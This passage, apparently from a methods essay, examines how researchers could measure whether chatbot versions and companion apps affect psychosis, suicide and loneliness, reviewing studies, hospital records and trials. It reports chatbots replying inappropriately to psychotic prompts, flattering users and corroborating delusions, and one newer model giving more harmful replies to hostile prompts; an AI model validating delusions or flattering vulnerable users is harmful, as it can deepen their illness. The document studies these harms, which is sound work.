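The April update was probably the sharpest change in behaviour. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI acknowledged that changes to the model's default personality could distress people. But users were exposed to the update for only four days. Among the 60 million assumed users, about 175 would develop a psychotic disorder in that time even without the update. If the update had doubled their risk, it would have added another 175 cases. Those patients would not all have reached a clinic that week. If they did so over the following six months, the extra cases would amount to about 2% of the total, or two standard deviations, which a slight change in trend could easily hide.

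GPT-5's arrival in August was a more lasting change, but people partly chose which version they used afterwards. Protests led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o for paying users, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), and those who went back to it were probably more attached to it than average. Comparing people who kept GPT-4o with people who accepted GPT-5 would bring back the confounding that a version change is supposed to remove. Researchers should instead compare all users before the switch with all users after it, including those who went back. This understates any difference between the models, but the two groups contain nearly the same people.

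Account settings don't always show which model answered. By October 2025, ChatGPT was moving some sensitive conversations from the model they began with to one OpenAI considered safer. A user who had selected GPT-4o could therefore get another model's reply in the conversations that matter most here. Only OpenAI's logs could show which model wrote each message.

People's use of the chatbot changed too. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) examined posts in a large online forum about ChatGPT. Among posts about ChatGPT's positive impact, the share about mental health rose from 14% before GPT-4o's release to 41% afterwards, while the share about productivity stayed at about 23%. If GPT-4o's warmer manner encouraged people to confide in it, the extra emotional use is part of the model's effect and researchers should not adjust for it. If lonelier people happened to join ChatGPT in those months,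 their arrival confounds the comparison. Following people who already had accounts before the release would help distinguish these explanations.

### How differently the versions respond

A version change can affect illness only if the versions behave differently. Shen and colleagues tested three versions of ChatGPT on 28 and 29 August 2025 in *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (2026). They wrote 79 prompts expressing psychotic symptoms, such as suspicion or grandiosity, and 79 similar prompts without such symptoms. Clinicians rated each reply as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate, without knowing which version had produced it.

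| Version | Odds of a worse rating for psychotic prompts, relative to control prompts (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 Auto, the paid default | 9.1 (4.2 to 21.0) |
| GPT-4o, the previous paid default | 14.2 (6.1 to 37.2) |
| Free version, used without an account | 43.4 (18.4 to 112.8) |

All three did badly, and the study is too small to show whether GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o. Dividing 9.1 by 14.2 gives 0.64, but the interval for that ratio is roughly 0.2 to 2.1 if we treat the two estimates as independent. The difference between GPT-5 and the free version is clearer, since GPT-5's odds ratio in the main analysis was about a third of the free version's (interval 0.16 to 0.68). A before-and-after study that treated August 2025 as the month when "ChatGPT became GPT-5" would miss this difference between paying users and people without an account.

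OpenAI's comparison was larger. Clinicians rated how GPT-4o and the October version of GPT-5 replied in difficult conversations. The newer model gave 39% fewer undesired responses on psychosis, mania and similar problems (677 replies), 52% fewer on self-harm and suicide (630) and 42% fewer on emotional reliance (507). Pairs of clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI had picked conversations that were likely to go wrong, so these percentages don't describe ordinary use.

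The change from August's GPT-5 to October's may have mattered more than the change from GPT-4o to GPT-5. On over 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, OpenAI's automated graders found that the October version followed the company's guidelines 92% of the time, against 27% for the August version. If OpenAI selected those conversations because the August version had failed them, part of the gap could be an artefact, since almost any other model would do better on them. Even so, a study with a single cut-off in August would count both versions as "GPT-5" and could miss an improvement that came two months later.

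Independent researchers have also found improvements. *Between Help and Harm* tested small versions of both models, and the one based on GPT-5 handled mental health crises more safely. But when Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, sent the same 726 hostile prompts about illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour to two generations of models, GPT-5 gave harmful replies more often than GPT-4o. The paper puts the overall increase at 8%, but the rates it reports, about 5% for GPT-4o and 27% for GPT-5, imply a much larger one. A model change could thus reduce one kind of harm while increasing another, so researchers would need to test for each separately.

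Single prompts also poorly represent the conversations in published cases, which often go on for weeks. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) argues that single-prompt tests can't detect gradual deterioration. A model might challenge a strange idea when it first comes up but agree with it after two hundred messages.

### From worse responses to more illness

Halving the number of bad responses does not halve illnesses, because many people who receive a bad response would have recovered, or become ill, whatever the chatbot said. A good response may also fail to help someone who is already convinced that their neighbours are spies, and a user who finds the new model cold may switch to a chatbot that agrees with everything they say.

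Every input in this example is assumed. Of 60 million users, 20,000 a year tell the chatbot about the early signs of a psychotic illness. The old model responds badly to 60% of them and the new one to 33%, a 45% reduction, similar to what OpenAI's clinicians found. One in a hundred people who get a bad response develops a psychotic disorder because of it.

| Assumed example, one year | Old model | New model |
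|---|---|---|
| People who get a bad response | 12,000 | 6,600 |
| Disorders caused by those responses | 120 | 66 |
| Other new cases among users | 15,960 | 15,960 |

The new model prevents 54 cases a year, which makes the change well worth making. But the total falls by only 0.3%, less than half a standard deviation, which is too small to detect in health records. If bad responses made one person in five ill, the new model would prevent 1,080 cases and the total would fall by about 6%, which a good study could detect. Engineers can use tests of responses to decide which model to ship long before any health data arrive, but the size of the health effect depends on how often bad responses make people ill, which these tests don't measure.

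### The 24 cases after GPT-4o's release

The search of hospital records at Vanderbilt, described earlier, found 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. In the published version, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) add that doctors documented 24 of the 28 cases after GPT-4o's release. They note that the study's design can't establish causation.

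The search covered 1 December 2022 to 15 April 2026, or 1,231 days. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, and 702 of those days (57%) came afterwards. Of the 28 cases, 24 occurred after the release, so the number of cases per day was 4.5 times as high as before. If cases had occurred at a constant rate throughout, about 16 would have come after the release, and the probability of 24 or more would have been about 1 in 800.

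But we shouldn't expect a constant rate per day for a product whose use was growing so fast. OpenAI announced 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 200 million in August 2024. *Performance of the ChatGPT-4o Language Model in Solving the Ophthalmology Specialization Exam* cites a Financial Times figure of 500 million by spring 2025. The number reached 700 million in July 2025, 800 million in October and, according to *AI in Psychotherapy*, roughly 900 million in 2026.

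Joining these figures with straight lines, starting from zero at ChatGPT's launch, gives an average of about 80 million weekly users before GPT-4o's release and 545 million after it. Multiplying by the number of days gives the person-time:

- before: 80 million × 529 days = 42 billion user-days
- after: 545 million × 702 days = 383 billion user-days

So about 90% of the user-time came after the release. If the risk per user had not changed, about 25 of the 28 cases would also have come after it. The hospital found 24, so these counts don't suggest that the risk per user rose.

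This comparison doesn't rule out that GPT-4o increased the risk. The rate ratio per unit of user-time is 0.67, but with only four cases before the release, the interval runs from 0.23 to 2.6. The risk per user could have fallen by about three quarters or more than doubled. The estimate also depends on how fast use grew around Nashville, where Vanderbilt is. Worldwide figures may exaggerate that growth, because Americans took up ChatGPT early.

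| Assumed share of user-time after the release | Cases expected after the release | Rate ratio, after against before |
|---|---|---|
| 57% (no growth in use) | 16 | 4.5 |
| 75% | 21 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 22 | 1.5 |
| 90% (from worldwide figures) | 25 | 0.67 |

Doctors also became more aware of the problem after newspapers began reporting on it in 2025. Suppose that from May 2025 Vanderbilt's clinicians were three times as likely to write down that a psychotic patient used a chatbot. That change and the worldwide growth in users would together raise the expected number after the release to about 27, even if GPT-4o was no more dangerous than its predecessors.

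A date after GPT-4o's release is also weak evidence that a person used GPT-4o. ChatGPT was the documented product in only 15 of the 28 cases. The period after the release also includes eight months when GPT-5 was ChatGPT's default, and those months account for about 55% of the user-time since May 2024. If risk per user stayed constant, about 11 of the 24 cases should date from GPT-4o's time as the default and 13 from GPT-5's. The paper doesn't split the cases at the switch to GPT-5. That split would be more informative than one in May 2024, because use changed less between the GPT-4o and GPT-5 periods and doctors in both had at least some reason to ask about chatbots. With 24 cases, though, only a very large difference would be detectable.

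### Replika and other lost companions

Companies sometimes remove a product or feature instead of replacing it. Replika is an app that offers an AI friend or partner. Until February 2023, subscribers could have sexual conversations with it. On 3 February, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data because of reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company removed the feature worldwide without warning. Companions that used to return users' affection now responded to it by asking to change the subject. On 24 March, the company let people who had signed up before February restore the old version.

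*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts from January and February 2023 on Reddit forums about Replika.

| Posts in Replika forums | Before 3 February | From 3 February |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 3,072 | 9,721 |
| Average per day | 93 | 374 |
| Containing mental health terms | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |

The share of posts with terms such as "I want to die" rose fivefold. Because people also posted four times as often, the number of such posts per day rose about twentyfold. Neither figure measures incidence among Replika's users. The 12,793 posts came from 3,784 people, while Replika had about 2.5 million active users, and upset users had the most reason to post. If contented users don't post, the share of distressed posts can rise several times over while the number of ill users stays the same.

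De Freitas and colleagues found that the share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points after the removal, but hardly changed around the same date in 2022 or after an ordinary Replika update in June 2023. So the reaction had little to do with the season or with updates in general. The researchers also read 100 posts related to serious mental health problems. Only 34 explicitly mentioned such struggles, but 32 of those blamed the change to Replika. This is good evidence that the removal upset people, but the researchers say this part of their work can't establish causation, and it contains no diagnoses.

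Do and colleagues looked for the same pattern across a wider set of disruptions to AI companions. They collected 30, including Replika's, the April 2025 GPT-4o update and GPT-4o's later removal, and 19 had enough Reddit data to compare the 90 days before with the 14 days after. They used general forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa as a comparison to account for other events. Expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal feeling increased immediately after the disruptions. The increases in stress and suicidal expression tended to be larger when users lost something central to the relationship.

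The size of that average effect is doubtful because of how the researchers chose the disruptions. They included one only if it provoked a documented negative reaction, except where users lost the companion completely. This left out changes that nobody minded, so the average must look worse than it would for all changes. The researchers also used automatic classifiers with a reported accuracy of about 90% to rate the posts, so false alarms could outnumber the truly suicidal posts. A surge of angry posts about a lost "friend" could add many more false alarms.

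Individual reactions to the loss of GPT-4o were often intense. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes users who wrote of grief and trauma and said goodbye to the model as if to someone who had died. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) used an interrupted time series to compare the mood and subjects of posts on a forum for people with AI partners before and after GPT-5's release. Forum posts can show within a day that users are upset, which no hospital database can do, but researchers would need to link users to medical records to learn whether any became ill.

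### Character.AI's age limit, and service outages

In October 2025, Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, announced that it would bar people under 18 from open-ended chats by late November. It had faced legal pressure after the suicide of a 14-year-old user. Do and colleagues report that it first limited users under 18 to two hours a day.

Unlike Replika's change, this one has an obvious comparison group, because users aged 18 and 19 kept their access. A difference-in-differences study could compare the change in their health that winter with the change among 16- and 17-year-olds. Both groups would have experienced the same news, holidays and growth in awareness among doctors. The comparison would be less convincing if many of the older group had just started university, or if many of the younger group had registered with a false age and kept chatting.

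Suicide is too rare to study this way, as with the school restrictions, but depression is far more common. If 18% of each age group were depressed, surveying 10,000 users in each group before the ban and again after it would give an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 2.2 percentage points. Only the company could easily find that many users.

The age limit allows a second comparison, because people regain access when they turn 18. Their birthdays fall throughout the year, so researchers could compare users' health in the weeks before and after. An 18th birthday changes other things too, such as which doctors a patient sees. Researchers could account for those changes by making the same comparison for people who turned 18 in the years before the ban, when the birthday didn't affect access.

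Outages cut off all of a chatbot's users without notice, and unless heavy traffic causes them, they are not caused by the users or their illnesses. But most last only hours, which is far too short to affect recorded psychosis. They might affect something people do immediately, such as contacting a crisis line. If a national line normally received 5,000 contacts in six hours, an outage of that length would have to raise the number by about 200, or 4%, to be distinguishable from chance variation. Even a clear rise would be hard to interpret, because it might mean that people were in greater distress or that people who would have confided in ChatGPT had turned to a trained human instead.

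Studies of chatbot outages and health would need hourly records. The closest existing work, *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), asked office workers who were going without chatbots to keep a diary. Each time they would have used a chatbot, they noted the task, their emotions and their stress on a scale from 1 to 5. This measures the inconvenience of losing a tool, which differs from losing a companion. Also, when one company's service is down, people can still use other companies' chatbots.

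### Why withdrawal is not exposure in reverse

People may feel worse after losing a chatbot even if it wasn't good for them. The loss may be painful in itself, like ending a bad relationship or stopping a drug. Harm the chatbot has already done may also persist. In a hypothetical example, a companion app had been causing ten extra cases of serious illness a month when its maker shut it down.

| Month after the shutdown | Cases prevented | Cases caused by the loss | Net change |
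|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 15 | +13 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | −7 |
| 4 and each later month | 10 | 0 | −10 |

A study that stopped after three months would find six more cases than expected, which might suggest that the app had protected people, but a study lasting a full year would find 84 fewer than expected. Do and colleagues' 14-day window and De Freitas and colleagues' four-week window both fall in the period when the effects of loss would be greatest.

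The effect of losing a model also depends on whether people can get it back. De Freitas and colleagues asked users of companion apps to imagine that an update had made their companion cold. Their mourning averaged 51 on a 100-point scale, or 39 if they could restore the old version. OpenAI may have softened the effect of removing GPT-4o in the same way when it partially restored access.

A voluntary break from AI assistants can instead reduce loneliness. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, using software that blocked more than thirty assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, whose members also saw more people in person. The longer break had no significant effect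 on their emotional state.

These participants had agreed to stop in return for $40 a week, knew when they would get AI back, and mostly used it for practical tasks. Only 3.2% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. The result is therefore consistent with the grief among Replika's users. Two weeks after the break, the 14-day group was still less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.16 standard deviations. That comparison is weaker because only 66% of the one-day group answered the follow-up survey, against 76% of the 14-day group, and those who dropped out may have differed.

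### Comparing people with themselves

Most of these studies compare whole groups at different times. If researchers know when each person used the system and when they were ill, they can compare that person's illness during periods of heavier and lighter use. Inherited risk, sex and childhood experience stay the same, so they can't distort the result, even if nobody has measured them.

The self-controlled case series, which the statistician Paddy Farrington developed in the 1990s to study vaccine safety, uses only people who had the illness. It asks whether their illnesses began during exposed time more often than the amount of exposed time would predict:

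rate ratio = (cases in exposed time / exposed time) / (cases in unexposed time / unexposed time)

Suppose 200 people had a first psychotic episode in the same year, and each used a chatbot heavily for eight weeks of that year and lightly or not at all for the other 44. If heavy use has no effect, about 31 of the episodes should begin in the heavy-use weeks (200 × 8/52). Suppose the actual number is 50.

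rate ratio = (50/8) / (150/44) = 1.83

The 95% interval is about 1.3 to 2.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But illness can cause heavy chatbot use. Many people sleep badly, withdraw from friends and develop odd preoccupations for weeks before a recognised psychotic episode. Someone in that state may well talk to a chatbot all night.

If 20 of the 50 people began using the chatbot heavily only because they were already becoming ill, their episodes are not evidence that it harmed them. Without those 20, the ratio is (30/8) / (150/44) = 1.10, so nearly all of the apparent effect disappears. Researchers can reduce the bias by dating each illness from its first symptoms instead of the hospital admission, but patients and families often can't say when the symptoms began. Chat logs might help, since a change in what someone writes about could come before the rise in their hours of use.

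Studying suicide requires a different version of the method, because the standard case series assumes that the event doesn't affect later exposure, and a person who has died can't use a chatbot. The case-crossover design, which the epidemiologist Malcolm Maclure introduced in 1991, avoids this problem by comparing a short period just before the event with an earlier period in the same person's life.

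Suppose researchers have the chat logs of 300 people who died by suicide. They check whether each person had a conversation of more than three hours on the last day, and whether they had one on the same weekday four weeks earlier. In this invented example, 45 people had a long conversation only on the last day and 30 only on the earlier day. The other 225 had one on both days or neither, so they do not affect the estimate. The estimated rate ratio is 45/30, or 1.5, with an interval from about 0.9 to 2.4.

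Comparing a person's chatbot use shortly before death with their earlier use is less informative when their use is constant. Someone who talks to a chatbot for hours every night has no ordinary night for comparison. Growth in use also biases the comparison, because everyone is more likely to have had a long conversation recently than a month ago, whether or not they are in danger. Researchers can correct for this growth by measuring the same change over the same dates in living users. Despair is harder to correct for, because it may both lengthen the conversations and lead to the death. The comparison would also miss harm that builds up slowly over a year, with or without the correction.

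Researchers could compare each patient's time under GPT-4o with their time under GPT-5. This would solve the problem of illness causing exposure, because OpenAI's release dates don't depend on any user's symptoms. But if everyone switches on one day, every patient's exposed time covers the same months, and researchers can't separate the model's effect from the effects of the season, the news or a change in how doctors record cases. The comparison would work much better if users got the new model at different times, for reasons unrelated to their health.

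## Comparing heavy and light users

If everyone in a country used chatbots, some people would still use them for ten minutes a week and others for five hours a day. If more use causes more harm, the incidence of harm should rise with the amount of use. Epidemiologists call this a dose-response gradient, and they can look for one without a group of non-users.

Researchers can also use a gradient to estimate the missing baseline. For example, the incidence of psychotic disorders might be 27 per 100,000 among people who use chatbots for one hour a week, 28 among those who use them for three hours and 30 among those who use them for seven. Incidence then rises by 0.5 per 100,000 with each extra hour, so extending a straight line to zero hours gives a baseline of 26.5, and the three-hour users have an excess of 1.5.

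Extrapolating the line to zero use is weak because the study includes no non-users. If most of the harm came from the first few minutes of use, everyone in the study would share it, just as everyone smoked in Rose's imaginary country, and the line would miss it. Hours are also a crude measure of dose, since one person may spend them on spreadsheets and another with a simulated romantic partner.

### Why heavy users differ from light ones

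Lonely or unwell people may use chatbots more. Suppose loneliness doubles the risk of an illness, and 40% of heavy users and 10% of light users are lonely. Heavy users will then fall ill at 1.27 times the rate of light users even if chatbots are harmless.

The illness itself can also increase chatbot use. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that people in the early stages of a first psychotic episode often search online about their delusional perceptions, and that chatbots can replace search engines for this. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old man who believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a mission. His parents first reported that he was spending most evenings alone with an AI after his diagnosis and six weeks of treatment. A survey that month would have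 recorded him as a heavy user with psychosis. The chatbot may have made his illness worse, but it is unlikely to have started it.

Another obstacle is that people don't know how much they use chatbots. Random mistakes in reported use usually make a real effect look smaller. For example, if a fifth of people are heavy users and heavy use doubles their risk, the true rate ratio is 2.0. If 30% of heavy users report light use and 10% of light users report heavy use, the measured ratio falls to about 1.5.

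If patients and healthy people misreport their use at different rates, a study can show an effect that doesn't exist. Suppose chatbots are harmless and a fifth of both groups are heavy users. If 20% of light users among the patients exaggerate enough to be counted as heavy users, but only 10% of healthy light users do, the odds ratio is about 1.4 instead of 1. Some brain tumour patients may have exaggerated their phone use in this way. Company logs would avoid both problems, though they would miss use through a second account or a competitor's chatbot.

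### The survey of psychosis risk

Benjamin Buck and Anne Julia Maheux surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 in July 2025, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Their paper, *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, analyses responses from 952 of them. Participants answered a 21-item questionnaire about experiences that can precede psychosis and how distressing these were. A distress score of 20 or more counted as elevated risk, and 267 people (28%) reached it.

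That definition of risk is very loose. At the European rate for ages 18 to 24, the 952 people would have about 0.4 new cases of psychotic disorder in a year, so hardly any of the 267 are likely to develop one soon. A high score means a clinician should look more closely.

About 89% of participants had used generative AI. Their average distress score was 13.9, versus 13.1 for the 106 who had never used it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Differences in distress did appear when users were compared with each other.

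| Among people who had used generative AI | Low risk | Elevated risk | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use it several times a day | 9.9% | 22.0% | 2.56 (1.71 to 3.83) |
| Start six or more conversations on a day of use | 9.5% | 18.0% | 2.10 (1.36 to 3.25) |
| Used it on the day of the survey | 30.5% | 42.7% | 1.70 (1.25 to 2.32) |
| Typically spend over 30 minutes per session | 10.4% | 13.3% | 1.32 (0.84 to 2.08) |
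| See an AI system as a therapist | 22.0% | 46.5% | 3.08 (2.24 to 4.24) |

The paper's abstract lists use of more than 30 minutes among the significant differences, but its detailed results show no significant difference in session length. This discrepancy matters because long sessions are what people most often suspect of feeding delusions.

The odds ratio of 2.56 comes from four counts. Among people at elevated risk, 53 used AI several times a day and 188 used it less. Among people at low risk, the counts were 60 and 544.

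odds ratio = (53 × 544) / (188 × 60) = 2.56

The formula gives the same answer whether it measures how much more often people at risk are heavy users or how much more often heavy users are at risk. The four counts don't show whether heavy use or risk came first. Frequent use might cause symptoms, symptoms might cause frequent use, or a third factor such as insomnia might cause both.

The survey also asked about delusion-like experiences with AI. In the elevated-risk group, 24.1% agreed that AI helped them make sense of secret messages intended only for them, compared with 6.9% of the low-risk group. Someone who already believes in secret messages will tend to score highly on both questionnaires, so this association would exist even if AI had changed nobody's beliefs. The association suggests that many people with unusual beliefs discuss them with chatbots, so how the chatbots reply is important.

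*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* covers 20,847 people, and those who used AI daily had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. A sample that large makes the result less likely to be due to chance, but like a smaller sample, it doesn't show whether the depression or the daily use came first.

Surveys of this kind give conflicting results about who is worse off. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions. But in *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, older people in Guangzhou who used AI for company were less lonely than others, and the difference was larger among those with fewer human connections. The technology may affect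 the two populations differently. The older people in Guangzhou who managed to set up a chatbot may also have been healthier or had more help from their families.

### Following people over time

Researchers can get closer to cause and effect by measuring the same people repeatedly. A common approach fits two equations:

later mental health = a × earlier mental health + b × earlier chatbot use

later chatbot use = c × earlier chatbot use + d × earlier mental health

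Here b is the influence of chatbot use on mental health, and d is the influence of mental health on chatbot use. Controlling for earlier levels keeps loneliness that a person already had at the start from counting as evidence that chatbots caused it.

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn used repeated surveys of this kind to follow adults in four English-speaking countries for a year. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2,149 people answered at least one of the four surveys and 979 answered all of them. Between 26% and 30% used chatbots socially at any one time.

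Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots socially more four months later, and that heavier social use tended to be followed by more isolation four months after that. However, they measured isolation with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected also went on to use chatbots more, but greater use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection. The evidence is therefore stronger that loneliness influences use than that use influences loneliness, though Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution.

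*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, and surveyed 439 of them (37%) again about a year later. How intensively people used chatbots at the start did not directly predict their later well-being (β = −0.03, p = 0.51). β is a standardised coefficient, so someone whose use was one standard deviation above average would score 0.03 standard deviations lower on well-being.

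The paper's main finding is an indirect effect, also about −0.03. Intensive users at the start tended to still be so a year later, and intensive users at that point had lower well-being. A similar calculation suggested that time with chatbots displaced time with people. Heavier users spent less time with others in person (β = −0.17), and those who spent less time with others felt worse.

The second survey measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being at the same time. Although the study lasted a year, it therefore shows no more about the order of the crucial links than a single survey would. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* makes the general point that such a calculation can't establish that the supposed intermediate step came first. A user whose friends moved away could show the same pattern. Also, 63% of the original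 sample was missing, so the result would be wrong if, for example, people who became happier were less likely to answer again.

*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, a three-wave study of Chinese students, found that perceived support was linked to loneliness in opposite directions. Students who felt more supported by AI went on to have more social anxiety (β = 0.16 between each pair of waves), and social anxiety predicted later loneliness (β = 0.20 and 0.23). But each extra point of perceived support at the second wave was associated with 0.071 points less loneliness at the third. A rise of one standard deviation in support (12.92 points) would correspond to about 0.9 points less loneliness on an eight-question scale.

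Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, review a study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. They conclude that symptoms precede heavier use more consistently than the reverse. That seems right for the published studies, though few of them followed teenagers and none of those described here measured new psychotic disorders or suicides.

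Showing that heavy use came before the harm doesn't rule out confounding. Someone who loses a job in March may start talking to a chatbot every night in April and become depressed in August, and the job loss could explain both. Comparing the same person over time doesn't solve this either, because the job loss happened at about the same time as the change in chatbot use.

### The trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab

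Random assignment is the most reliable way to remove these differences, but it works only for what the researchers assign. In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a trial in which 981 adults used ChatGPT every day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended).

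Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial could not show whether using it is better or worse than not using it. Participants chose how long to use it beyond a short daily minimum.

In a March 2025 summary, OpenAI reported that voice modes were associated with better well-being when used briefly and worse outcomes when used for long periods each day. The engaging voice did no worse than the neutral voice or text. In a later version of the paper, the assigned modes and conversation types had no significant effect on any of the four main outcomes: loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

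The clearest pattern in the trial was that people who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. This result is observational, because randomisation made the text and voice groups similar but not the heavy and light users within each group. People who were more vulnerable to begin with may have talked to ChatGPT for longer.

Researchers have to randomise the amount of use to learn its effect. Zhao and colleagues' trial, described earlier, came close by randomising the length of a break from AI assistants. It found a small fall in loneliness, which is stronger evidence that use affects loneliness than the correlation in the OpenAI–MIT trial, even though that correlation comes from more people over a longer period.

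### Randomising how friendly the chatbot is

Dose can also mean how strongly a chatbot shows a trait. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, altered the internal activity of an openly available model to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". At the highest of five settings it expressed emotions and showed a personal interest in the user, and at the lowest it was cold and formal. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults each to one of the settings for short conversations every weekday for four weeks.

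| Outcome | Relationship-seeking versus relationship-avoiding models |
|---|---|
| Sadness when conversations end | +6.0 points out of 100 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 points out of 100 |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 points |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 standard deviations (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health after a month | +0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10) |

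Attachment was highest at a moderately friendly setting and lower at the friendliest one, so it would be wrong to fit a straight line to these results or to compare only the two extremes. The typical model released in 2025 was a little less friendly than the setting that produced the most attachment.

Kirk and colleagues also report a "number needed to harm" of 23, which is the number of people who would have to use a relationship-seeking model for one more person to show signs of dependency. They counted a person as showing signs of dependency if their sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month while their liking for the model fell, so the figure doesn't measure illness. The p-value of 0.025 is from a one-sided test, and the usual two-sided test would give about 0.05.

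Participants randomly assigned to emotional conversations ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to discuss politics (−0.06 standard deviations). But the emotional group did about as well as people in a parallel study who talked to the model only once, while the politics group did better. Discussing politics may therefore have helped people a little, rather than emotional conversations harming them. This explanation is tentative because the researchers didn't randomise people between the two studies.

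Neither trial had a group that used no chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) included one, assigning people either to chat with Replika or to play word games for three weeks. Replika had no significant effect on their social health. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health*, randomised 977 students and found that an AI intervention designed as treatment reduced anxiety more than group therapy or a waiting list did. That result is weak evidence about the effects of confiding in an ordinary chatbot.

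### Why these trials can't measure psychosis

The OpenAI–MIT trial observed 981 people for four weeks, which is about 75 person-years. At the usual rate of 26.6 per 100,000, the expected number of new psychotic disorders is

75 × 26.6 / 100,000 = 0.02

Researchers would have to run the trial about 50 times to expect a single case. Even if ChatGPT made psychosis ten times as common, the expected number of cases in one trial would be only 0.2, with an 82% chance of seeing none.

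When a study finds no cases, the upper 95% limit on the number of cases is about three. Three cases in 75 person-years is 4,000 per 100,000 person-years, or about 150 times the normal incidence. A trial of this size with no cases of psychosis would therefore rule out only an effect larger than that, which psychiatric wards across the country would already have noticed. Adding the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues and the twelve weeks of Shoshani and colleagues' study would raise the total to about 460 person-years and the number of cases expected at the normal incidence to 0.12.

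Suicide is even rarer, with about 0.01 deaths expected in the OpenAI–MIT trial. Only a trial with millions of participants could measure such outcomes directly.

### Intermediate outcomes

Small trials can measure changes that might lead to illness, such as lost sleep or stronger conviction in a false belief. Nagata and colleagues cite studies in which even one interaction with a flattering AI made people surer that they were right and less willing to accept responsibility in a dispute. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* cites research linking flattering chatbots to more extreme attitudes and overconfidence. But overconfidence in an ordinary dispute is very different from a delusion.

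An intermediate outcome predicts illness only if the chatbot causes the change in that outcome, and the change causes the illness rather than being an early sign of it. The effect must also last long enough to matter, and the chatbot can't have other effects that cancel it out, such as persuading people to see a doctor.

Sleep shows how much depends on these conditions. Assume that a chatbot raises the share of its 60 million users with severe sleep loss from 10% to 12%, and that severe sleep loss triples the risk of a psychotic disorder. The incidence would rise by a factor of

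(0.88 + 0.12 × 3) / (0.90 + 0.10 × 3) = 1.033

With about 15,960 cases expected among these users, that is roughly 530 extra cases a year. But poor sleep is often an early symptom of psychosis. If the causal effect of sleep loss were a rate ratio of 1.5 instead of 3, the excess would be about 150. A trial with around 3,800 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the change in sleep, but it wouldn't show whether the excess was closer to 530 or 150.

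An intervention can improve a proxy without improving the outcome it stands for. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats predicted death. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, patients on two of these drugs died more often than patients on a placebo, even though the drugs did suppress the heartbeats. In a milder example, Kirk and colleagues' trial, friendlier models improved people's mood straight after a conversation, but a month of using them had no measurable benefit for emotional health.

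Like tests of a model's responses, intermediate outcomes can help a company choose between versions, even though they don't give a number of illnesses.

### Negative controls

A negative control is a comparison in which the chatbot can't plausibly have had an effect. If heavy users still look worse, something other than the chatbot must explain it. Researchers can use an outcome that AI shouldn't affect, much as Bridge and colleagues used homicides, or look at use that began after the illness.

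In this invented study, researchers use company logs from January 2026 to find a million heavy users and a million light users of the same age and sex, then link both groups to health records.

| Assumed example | Heavy users | Light users | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First psychotic disorder during 2026 | 480 | 300 | 1.6 |
| Broken bone during 2026 | 12,000 | 10,000 | 1.2 |
| First psychotic disorder during 2021 | 450 | 300 | 1.5 |

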